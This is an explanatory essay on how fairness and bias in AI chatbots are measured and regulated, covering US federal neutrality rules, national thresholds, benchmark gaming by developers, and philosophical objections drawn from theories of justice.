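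The principle of truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The principle of ideological neutrality requires them to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma, but OMB's version of the principle omits the example. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

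In most equity guidelines, an output is biased if it disadvantages, demeans or leaves out a group, and the remedy can include correcting the effects of past exclusion. The two definitions agree more often than the political dispute suggests. The table shows how each would probably apply to some outputs.

| Output | Equity definition | Federal definition |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement that women are worse at surgery | biased | biased |
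| America's Founding Fathers drawn as Black men in a history lesson | a mistake that helps nobody | biased |
| Fictional surgeons who are nearly all men, as in the training data | biased | acceptable, since nobody intended it |
| Fictional surgeons who are half women because of a hidden instruction | acceptable, perhaps a remedy | biased, if the instruction is ideological |
| The same surgeons, with the instruction published | acceptable | acceptable |

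The second row describes the kind of picture that led Google to withdraw Gemini's first image feature. The real disagreement is in the third and fourth rows. The federal neutrality rule applies to what developers do on purpose, so it allows a skew inherited from the training data but forbids some attempts to correct it.

There is a good case for that rule. A government serves citizens who disagree about affirmative action and much else, and few of them would want a company to settle such questions secretly inside a tool that officials use. Asking for truth also protects minorities, because many stereotypes are false. The exception for visible judgements lets an agency seek a more diverse set of pictures, as long as it can see how the model produces them.

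The main objection is that leaving a skew alone is also a choice. A developer selects the training data, hires the raters and decides which patterns to fix, so there is no untouched version of the model to treat as neutral. The order is also inconsistent, because it forbids all ideological dogmas but names only one. Someone may regard it as a fact that past discrimination still shapes who becomes a surgeon, while the order associates such views with ideology. Under the principle of truth-seeking, evidence could settle part of this dispute, but not what anyone ought to do about the cause.

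### How to test for neutrality

OMB does not set a passing score. Agencies must obtain four things from the seller of a language model: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies can also ask for details such as hidden instructions, content filters, changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and bias test results. OMB's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics.

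Such a test is a counterfactual test that varies opinions instead of names. An auditor might ask a model for 200 persuasive letters in favour of policies such as a higher minimum wage, and 200 against. Suppose the model refuses 4 of the first set (2 percent) and 22 of the second (11 percent). The 9-point gap has a margin of error of about 4.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditor could also have people rate the letters for quality, since a model can produce letters for both sides but write one side's badly.

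Equal treatment is a reasonable standard for the minimum wage, where informed people disagree about both effects and values, but a bad one for the shape of the Earth. A model that argued equally confidently for and against a round Earth would score perfectly on neutrality but break the rule on truth. Someone therefore has to decide which topics have a factual answer, and many political disputes are partly about which topics do. Tests of difference awareness have the same problem.

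The choice of pairs also matters. A set built around the positions of the two main American parties would treat the midpoint between them as neutral, even though that midpoint shifts over time, and would miss any view that both parties reject.

OMB also mentions benchmarks that compare a model's accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. BBQ, the question-answering test for stereotypes, makes a similar comparison. A model that answers "unknown" when the text doesn't identify the culprit avoids a stereotype and acknowledges uncertainty, so it does well under either definition of unbiased. The two sides could share a test for questions with a definite answer.

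Enforcement depends mostly on the sellers. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, objects that the guidance lets sellers evaluate themselves and is weak on existing contracts, which agencies need to change only where practicable. An agency can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation, but without a threshold, the two could argue at length about whether a 9-point gap counts as one. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

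### Guidance that leaves the number open

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary profile of generative AI risks in July 2024. It lists harmful bias and homogenisation among twelve risks. The profile recommends measuring how well a system works for different groups and suggests metrics, including versions of independence and separation, but sets no acceptable value for any of them. A year later the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its broader framework for AI risks. A company that had based its tests on the official guidance might reasonably have wondered whether the government still wanted such tests.

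Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published an assessment tool for government bodies in 2025, instructing each agency to set its own acceptance criteria. This suits the variety of government work. A tax helpline might require equally accurate answers for people still learning English, while a museum might care more about who appears in its pictures. But an agency could also choose a criterion that its system already meets. This would be harder to hide if the agency wrote the criterion down before the test and published it.

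### Who chooses and who checks

The approaches differ in what they measure, but also in who has the power to call a result good enough.

| Rule | What it measures | Who chooses the threshold | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/T 45654 | Share of answers free of 31 risks | The state, at 90% | The provider; regulators and outside testers can use the same method |
| EU, high-risk systems | Examination of data and steps against bias | Largely the provider | Usually the provider, supervised by national authorities |
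| US, four-fifths rule | Ratio of selection rates | Federal agencies, at 80% | Agencies and courts |
| New York City | The same ratio, published | Nobody | An independent auditor |
| US, federal purchasing | Truthfulness and neutrality, mostly through documents | The buying agency | The buying agency, using the seller's evidence |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Notices, records and consumer rights | Not applicable | The attorney general |
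| NIST profile | Suggested metrics | The user of the profile | Nobody |
| Australia | Criteria specific to each use | The agency | The agency |

The two rules that set a numerical pass mark measure different things. China's test applies to the generated text, so a model that never recommends a woman for a job could pass if it words each rejection politely. The four-fifths rule would detect that bias but not an insult in a rejection letter. An employer would need both kinds of test to protect applicants from both problems.

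A fixed pass mark makes it clear when a company has failed, but it also gives companies a reason to aim just above it. A state that writes the list of risks can include political criticism alongside prejudice, as China does. Companies that set their own thresholds can fit the test to the use, but they have an obvious interest in passing. New York's arrangement suggests a compromise in which the law sets the method, an outsider applies it and the public sees the result. This works for impact ratios because everyone calculates them the same way, but nobody has yet agreed on a comparable formula for stories or advice.

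### Laws about decisions, applied to text

Discrimination law mostly deals with decisions that disadvantage a particular person. A court asks whether an employer, landlord or shop treated that person worse than it treated, or would have treated, somebody else. A stereotyped story has no such victim, and a reader who came to think of nursing as women's work could hardly prove a loss in court.

Quality-of-service gaps fit the law better, because British and European law also cover the provision of services. If a bank's chatbot gave vaguer answers to customers with Nigerian names, they would be getting worse service, but they would probably never find out, because they wouldn't see other customers' answers. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for the public bodies that enforce equality law in Europe, lists this problem among those still open,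 along with unclear thresholds and the use of statistics as evidence in court.

Selection rates are also hard to apply to generated text, because they require a yes-or-no outcome and text doesn't come with one. Someone has to choose a cutoff, and that choice can determine whether a system passes. Suppose a chatbot writes 100 reference letters for women and 100 for men from the same facts, and raters score each letter from 1 to 5. If a letter must score at least 4 to count as strong, and 28 of the women's letters and 40 of the men's qualify, the ratio is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the cutoff is 3, and 88 of the women's letters and 90 of the men's qualify, the ratio is 0.98, which passes.

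Generated text also makes it harder to say who is responsible. An employer decides to reject an applicant, but the text that influenced the decision may come from a model built by one company, adapted by another and given instructions by a third. OMB notes that a buyer gets less information the further the seller is from the original developer. The equality bodies have a related difficulty with groups that the law doesn't list. If a model wrote worse letters for people who hedge, or for graduates of a less prestigious college, those people might have no protected characteristic to rely on.

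A legislature could avoid some of these problems by prohibiting stereotyped content directly, as China does. It would then need rules for quotation, fiction and accurate statements about group averages, which researchers already find hardest to score. In a country with strong protection for free speech, it would also have to persuade a court that the state may decide how chatbots portray groups of people, such as nurses.

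## Arguments over whether justice can be measured at all

Anyone who sets a pass mark for fairness assumes that a score can show how just a system is. Critics have four main objections: people disagree about what justice is, fairness depends on what a system is for, injustice lies in institutions more than in text, and developers learn to pass whatever test they face.

### Three theories, one chatbot

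The objection from disagreement runs as follows:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what justice requires.
2. A measure of justice has to say which results are better and which are worse.
3. Whatever it says, it will agree with some of these people and contradict others.
4. So no measure of justice is neutral.

Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, describe six conceptions of justice in Western philosophy, which differ over what a society owes people, to whom, and on what basis. They then imagine redesigning COMPAS, the American tool that predicts reoffending, to fit each conception. A version based on free-market justice would put a price on a defendant's liberty, much as the American bail system already does. It would make no predictions, so equal error rates, the subject of the original dispute about COMPAS,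 would not apply to it. A version based on need would start from how detention affects someone's job, home and relationships.

Even people who agree that justice is about equality can score the same AI system differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes three influential theories. John Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, sex, race or talents. He thought they would secure equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and after that would allow social and economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst-off. Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that result from people's choices but want to correct those that result from bad luck, such as being born with a disability. Relational egalitarians care more about whether people treat one another as equals, without domination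 or contempt, than about how much each person has.

Suppose a city is choosing between three versions of a chatbot that helps unemployed people claim benefits.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers for fluent English speakers | 95% | 80% | 85% |
| Correct answers for people learning English | 70% | 68% | 65% |
| Gap | 25 points | 12 points | 20 points |
| Asks claimants if losing their job was their own fault | yes | yes | no |
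| Theory most likely to favour it | Rawls | luck egalitarianism | relational egalitarianism |

Rawls's rule about the worst-off favours version A, because people learning English do better under it than under any other version. Nobody chooses their first language, so a luck egalitarian has a reason to prefer version B, which has the smallest gap between the groups. But both groups do worse under B than under A, and many luck egalitarians would give that more weight than the smaller gap. A relational egalitarian would object to both versions because each interrogates claimants.

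The question about fault helps a luck egalitarian separate bad luck from choice. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson criticised luck egalitarianism partly because it could justify this kind of intrusive scrutiny of the poor. She also pointed out that it would deny support to people who chose to care for a relative instead of working for a wage.

Rawls wrote about a society's basic institutions rather than single products. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, argues that Rawls's principles also apply to organisations that provide or use AI, because they profoundly affect people's lives. Westerstrand's first guideline is that an AI system must not threaten anyone's basic liberties, and no benefit under a later guideline can excuse a breach. If the city used version A to monitor claimants' political views, A would fail however well it served people learning English.

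One reply is that no measure is neutral and none has to be. An inflation rate depends on which goods statisticians put in the basket, but people still find it useful because the basket is public. Similarly, the city could announce that it judges its chatbot by the share of correct answers for the worst-served group, and explain why. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy*, describes "fairness" in computing as a placeholder for several egalitarian ideas. Sahlgren argues that a formal metric can't guide anyone without a substantive idea of fairness, including which groups matter. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka warn that if nobody states that idea, one conception will apply by default.

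This reply works well for a researcher who publishes a score that others can ignore. It is weaker for a regulator, who would be imposing one theory of justice on companies and citizens who reject it. The regulator would also need another source of authority, such as a vote in parliament.

### Fair for which use

The second objection is that no one can certify a general-purpose model as fair by a single standard. Fairness depends on a system's use and the people it affects, and a general-purpose model has no fixed use or population.

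Anthis and colleagues support this with examples in which information that is improper in one task is necessary in another. A lender may want to exclude an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know that a patient is pregnant. Removing the information from the model would make it fairer for lending but worse for medicine. They also cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no non-trivial model can be fair for every population it might serve.

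Testing every case separately would take a lot of work. A company checking 10 uses in 20 countries for 8 protected characteristics would need 1,600 tests. If it also checked every pair of characteristics, such as race and sex together, it would need 7,200 in total.

Another difficulty is that models that are each fair can produce unfair results when combined. Suppose an employer uses one model to screen CVs and another to screen written answers, and each passes half of the men and half of the women. If both models pass the same men, but their choices among the women are unrelated, 50 men in 100 get through both screens and only 25 women in 100 do.

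Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, make a related argument about European law. Courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and which statistics to admit. The law deliberately sets no fixed threshold, because the acceptable disparity depends on the type of harm, whether it affects a minority and whether it reflects a wider injustice. Software that needs a fixed rule therefore can't apply the law. But Wachter and colleagues also warn that companies could exploit this flexibility by choosing whichever metric makes them look fairest.

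They propose giving courts a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence. It compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people accepted, within categories that matter to the decision. In this invented example, 100 women and 100 men apply for two jobs.

| | Women accepted | Men accepted | Women refused | Men refused | Women's share of accepted | Women's share of refused |
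|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| Job 2 | 12 | 48 | 8 | 32 | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 28 | 52 | 72 | 48 | 35% | 60% |

Overall, women make up 60 percent of those refused but only 35 percent of those accepted, a disparity of 25 points. This disparity arises because most women applied for the job that accepted fewer people, and within each job it is zero. That might clear the employer, unless its own advertisements had steered women towards the job that was harder to get. A judge can use the statistic to see what to investigate, but still has to decide the case.

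The usual answer to the objection is to test the deployed system instead of the model. The city's benefits chatbot has a known purpose and known users, so the city can choose a standard that suits them. Binns draws on the idea, associated with the philosopher Michael Walzer, that different areas of life have different rules of fairness. A job may go to the best-qualified applicant, but the right to vote shouldn't depend on talent or effort. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that explains how to register to vote should serve everybody equally well, while one that assesses job applicants may distinguish between them by qualifications.

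Testing the deployed system also catches changes that testing the model alone would miss. Many companies connect a model to a search tool that adds documents to each prompt. *No Free Lunch* (2024) reports that this technique can undermine a model's fairness even when users are careful about the documents.

Anthis and colleagues recommend such tests and also want companies to share data on how people actually use their models. They acknowledge that they haven't derived their argument mathematically and that a new definition of fairness might avoid the problem. For now, their conclusion is convincing when applied to a certificate of fairness for a whole model, but it doesn't apply to the benefits chatbot. A general assistant such as ChatGPT falls in between. Its developer could test the most common uses and publish the list, so people would know which uses were untested.

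### Polite eviction letters

A landlord could use a chatbot with perfect fairness scores to write eviction letters. Each would be equally polite whatever the tenant's name, and the tenants would still lose their homes. This is the idea behind the third objection:

1. Injustice consists mainly in how institutions distribute power and opportunity.
2. A model's outputs are at most a symptom of that.
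3. Removing a symptom can leave the cause as it was.
4. So a model with faultless outputs may do nothing to reduce injustice.

The objection owes much to the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that theorists concentrate on who ends up with what and neglect the institutions and power relations that produce the result. Her five "faces" of oppression are exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, violence and cultural imperialism. Of these, a test of generated text could most easily detect cultural imperialism, in which a dominant group's experience becomes the norm for everyone.

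Young's best-known example of structural injustice is Sandy, a single mother who can't find an affordable flat near her work. The landlords and agents she meets follow the rules and treat her decently, but she still faces homelessness. The landlords would pass a counterfactual test, because they would treat anyone with her income the same way.

Other writers have applied this idea to software. Anna Lauren Hoffmann argues in *Where Fairness Fails* (2019) that research on fair algorithms shares the weaknesses of discrimination law, which focuses on individual wrongdoers and a narrow set of goods. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) quotes the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's finding that "algorithmic fairness does not accommodate structural injustices in its current scope". *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), on AI in education, cites an objection by Hanna and colleagues that comparing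 groups mathematically hides the hierarchy between them. For example, a simple test would treat a five-point gap against Black applicants the same as one against white applicants, despite their different histories.

### The complaint nobody sends

A structural wrong can also affect what people know and whom they believe. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this epistemic injustice and distinguishes two kinds. In testimonial injustice, a listener believes someone less because of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the concepts that a group needs to understand or explain its own experience. Transgender people, for example, have often had to describe themselves to people who had no concept of what they meant.

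*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) applies these ideas to chatbots and image generators. Tests of outputs can detect some of its examples. When researchers asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, about Israeli airstrikes, it reported more deaths in Arabic than in Hebrew. An auditor could easily find this with a counterfactual test that asks the same question in both languages. In another example, Midjourney gave Native Americans and Japanese warriors the broad grins of a modern American group photograph, which a historian looking at the pictures would notice.

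Other harms leave no output to examine. Kay and colleagues describe one such harm, testimonial smothering, which is the philosopher Kristie Dotson's term for when people stop speaking because they expect not to be believed. Their opening example of epistemic injustice is Flint, Michigan, where officials repeatedly dismissed complaints about foul, discoloured tap water until academic investigations found dangerous levels of lead.

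Suppose a city like Flint had used a chatbot to handle water complaints, and it politely told every resident, in the same words, to run the tap for a minute. If people in the worst-affected district decided that complaining was pointless and stopped, there would be no further replies to them for anyone to score. An auditor who sent test complaints under different names would get identical replies, and the falling number of complaints might even look like success.

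Similar silences can affect whole languages. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) argues that hermeneutical injustice arises when a language is in everyday use but barely present in digital data. If a chatbot can't understand that language, speakers will probably stop using it with the chatbot, and records of real chats won't show what they would have asked. *Equity Bias* (2026) concludes that better data and better models aren't enough to solve such problems.

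The city could still have discovered the silence by surveying residents or by comparing complaints with lead levels in each district. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) attempts to quantify harms of this kind for decision systems. The Flint example therefore shows that testing outputs is insufficient, but the harm may still be measurable.

### A symptom worth treating

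Defenders of output tests can accept most of what Young and her followers believe. An applicant who loses an interview because of her name would be right to want that fixed even if no one can yet reform the labour market.

Measurements can also provide evidence about social structures. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* interprets fairness metrics as attempts to detect structural injustice. On this view, a gap between groups in a model's results is a reason to investigate the society that produced the data.

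*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes a more specific test, based on whether a piece of evidence would still be informative in a world without structural injustice. It compares a camera system that reports a crime in progress with software that predicts crime from past patterns. The camera would still be informative in a just world, but the patterns might not be, because past injustice helped to create them. The same test could apply to a landlord's chatbot. A record of unpaid rent would still show a debt in a just world, but a postcode might predict very little. But nobody can observe a just world, so people may disagree about what it would contain.

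The objection is therefore a good reason not to infer too much from a favorable result. Truong and colleagues warn that arbitrary metrics can hide serious harms by creating a false sense of security. A landlord who publishes the chatbot's fairness score could also publish the number of evictions, so that nobody mistakes the score for a measure of evictions.

### Training to the test

The fourth objection is that once people care about a score, the easiest way for developers to improve it may be to change only what the test examines. The score then improves more than the quality it is supposed to represent. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

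Word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers, are a clear example. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that a widely used set associated "computer programmer" with men and "homemaker" with women. They and others developed methods meant to remove the association. Anthis and colleagues describe a 2019 study in which Gonen and Goldberg found that words with similar stereotypes still resembled one another afterwards, so the methods were "mostly hiding the bias rather than removing it".

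For language models, the most common target is BBQ, the question-answering test for stereotypes. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) describes it as the standard fairness test and lists many studies that adjusted a model and then used BBQ to judge the result. In one, Wei and colleagues reduced gender bias on BBQ by training models on morally ambiguous stories with neutral judgements. *Fairness Mediator* (2025) judges a method's effectiveness by how close it brings the BBQ bias score to zero. This gives researchers a reason to prefer methods that work on questions of this type, though it doesn't mean that anyone trained on the test questions.

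The evidence on whether such improvements are genuine is mixed. *Breaking the Benchmark* (2025) found that small changes to the context of BBQ questions could bring out stereotypes again, and concluded that fairness training has only superficial effects. But in *Breaking Bias, Building Bridges* (2024), a LLaMA model trained on the paper's own prompts also did better on BBQ, which has a different format. Karvonen and Marks adjusted activations in hiring models and likewise reduced a gap between colleges that they hadn't targeted. Training can therefore reduce bias beyond the test, but a better score on the test alone can't show that it has.

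Developers can also improve a score without changing the model. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways: leaving certain groups out of the analysis, and trying different metrics until one gives a good result. A third way is to change the wording of the prompt, which affects both BBQ and difference awareness scores. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* tested 22 combinations of prompts and found that the bias score of the small model Llama 3.2 3B on ambiguous questions about disability ranged from 0.011 to 0.170, so a company could report only the lower figure.

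Schools have a similar problem with exams, so they keep the questions secret and change them every year. An auditor could do the same and compare the scores with those from the public test. If a model gets 98 percent on 500 public questions and 90 percent on 500 new ones of equal difficulty, the gap is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 3. That would be good evidence that the public score was inflated, and the gap would estimate by how much.

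Outsiders can't check whether an auditor's hidden questions are any good, though the auditor could publish each set after using it. A company may see the questions when the auditor sends them to a model on the company's servers, so a set may not stay secret for long.

Tests made in different places are harder to train for than a single test, and they cover stereotypes that a single test would miss. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Chinese, Korean and Basque adaptations of BBQ. The Korean team removed or changed questions that didn't fit Korean society, added new ones and surveyed Koreans about the stereotypes. A developer could eventually train for all these tests too, but would have to deal with a much wider range of prejudice to do so.

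### Better without being perfect

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen offers a way to measure justice that doesn't require agreement on a complete theory of it. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he argues that people can often tell which of two arrangements is more just without knowing what a perfectly just society would look like, much as they can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing the height of Everest.

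Sen accepts that some disagreements will remain. In his example, three children want the same flute. Only the first can play it, the second is poor and has no toys, and the third made it. Each has a serious claim, and reasonable people will disagree about who should get it. But they may still agree on other comparisons, for example that any of the three has a better claim than a thief.

The city could apply this to its benefits chatbot. Suppose a new version D answers 95 percent of questions correctly for fluent speakers and 85 percent for people learning English, and doesn't ask claimants whose fault it was that they lost their jobs. Version D is better than C under all three theories, because the worst-served group does better, the gap is smaller and claimants get the same respect. D also has a smaller gap than B, but a luck egalitarian who wants the question about fault might still hesitate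 to choose D over B. The city can therefore rule out C without settling the dispute about B.

Measurement of this kind gives an incomplete ranking, which is less convenient than a single score but doesn't hide any disagreement. It also suits a chatbot that may serve people in a hundred countries. Westerstrand notes Sen's criticism that Rawls's theory applies poorly beyond a single society, and users in different countries are more likely to agree that a particular answer is demeaning than to agree on a theory of justice.

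People using the comparative approach may agree only on the easy cases. They could use it to condemn a chatbot that insults Romani people, but not to decide what share of fictional surgeons should be women. The approach can also favour small improvements over larger reforms, because a slightly better chatbot always ranks above the existing one. A city that only compared versions of a chatbot might never consider whether people would be better off talking to a member of staff.

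### The right to an answer

Other proposals judge the procedure rather than the output. One criterion is redress, which means that a person harmed by a system can challenge the result, get a reasoned answer and have a mistake corrected. Kay and colleagues cite a prisoner who was denied parole after a wrong COMPAS assessment and remained in prison even though he gave officials evidence of the error. People who disagree about whether fairness requires equal error rates can agree that he should have had an effective way to appeal.

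Redress is fairly easy to measure. A city could track what share of complaints about its chatbot it answers within 30 days and what share lead to a correction, then compare these rates between groups. The number of complaints alone would be a poor indicator, as the Flint example shows.

An auditor can avoid that problem by sending test complaints. Suppose the auditor submits 600 complaints about real mistakes, half in fluent English and half in a learner's English. The city corrects 85 percent of the mistakes reported in fluent English and 60 percent of those reported in a learner's English. The 25-point gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the complaints system is clearly worse for learners. The test would take up staff time. It also can't measure how many real people never complain, so the city would need a survey as well.

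A fair procedure doesn't guarantee a fair result. An appeals office could answer every complaint promptly and reject them all for bad reasons. Redress also comes after the harm, and depends on the person knowing about it. Someone who doesn't know that her neighbour got a clearer answer has no reason to appeal. Redress is therefore most useful for decisions such as parole and benefits, where people know the result, and least useful for stereotypes spread over thousands of stories.

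### Letting the affected groups choose

Participation is another procedural criterion. If a measure has to rest on a contested view of justice, the people whom the system affects could choose that view. They could decide which harms to test for, write the questions and set the threshold. Felkner and colleagues, for example, built the benchmark WinoQueer (2023) from a survey in which LGBTQ+ people described harmful stereotypes about themselves.

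Affected groups may know about harms that developers would overlook. Having them write the test also reduces the risk of testimonial injustice, because it treats them as a source of knowledge about their own lives. But participation isn't neutral either. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka classify letting groups define their own needs as part of one conception of justice, which they call social justice. A utilitarian would measure everyone's well-being from an impersonal standpoint, and might overrule a group that had misjudged its own interests.

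Participation is also difficult to do well. Truong and colleagues review studies in which developers struggled to involve affected people meaningfully. Members of the public also interpreted the same metric differently depending on how researchers explained it. A company could therefore influence the result of a consultation by choosing how to explain the metric. An assessor should ask who wrote the explanation, whether participants could reject the company's preferred metric, and whether their participation changed anything, since a count of meetings would not show any of this.

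Affected communities can also disagree among themselves. Truong and colleagues note that researchers often end up deciding which concerns take priority, without a consistent method. Letting the communities vote instead may not produce an answer. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three aims for the benefits chatbot.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | accuracy | respectful tone | access to a person |
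| Group 2 | respectful tone | access to a person | accuracy |
| Group 3 | access to a person | accuracy | respectful tone |

Two of the three groups prefer accuracy to a respectful tone, two prefer a respectful tone to access to a person, and two prefer access to a person to accuracy. Whichever aim the city puts first, two of the groups would prefer a different one. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

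The city could avoid ranking the aims by setting a minimum for each. The groups would then have to agree on three thresholds, and money spent on staff to answer the phone wouldn't be available to improve accuracy. Disagreement within a group is harder to see, because the people who attend meetings may not share the views of those who stay at home. The city could at least survey each group more widely and publish the range of answers beside its decision and the reasons for it. People who lost the argument would then know what to challenge at the next review.
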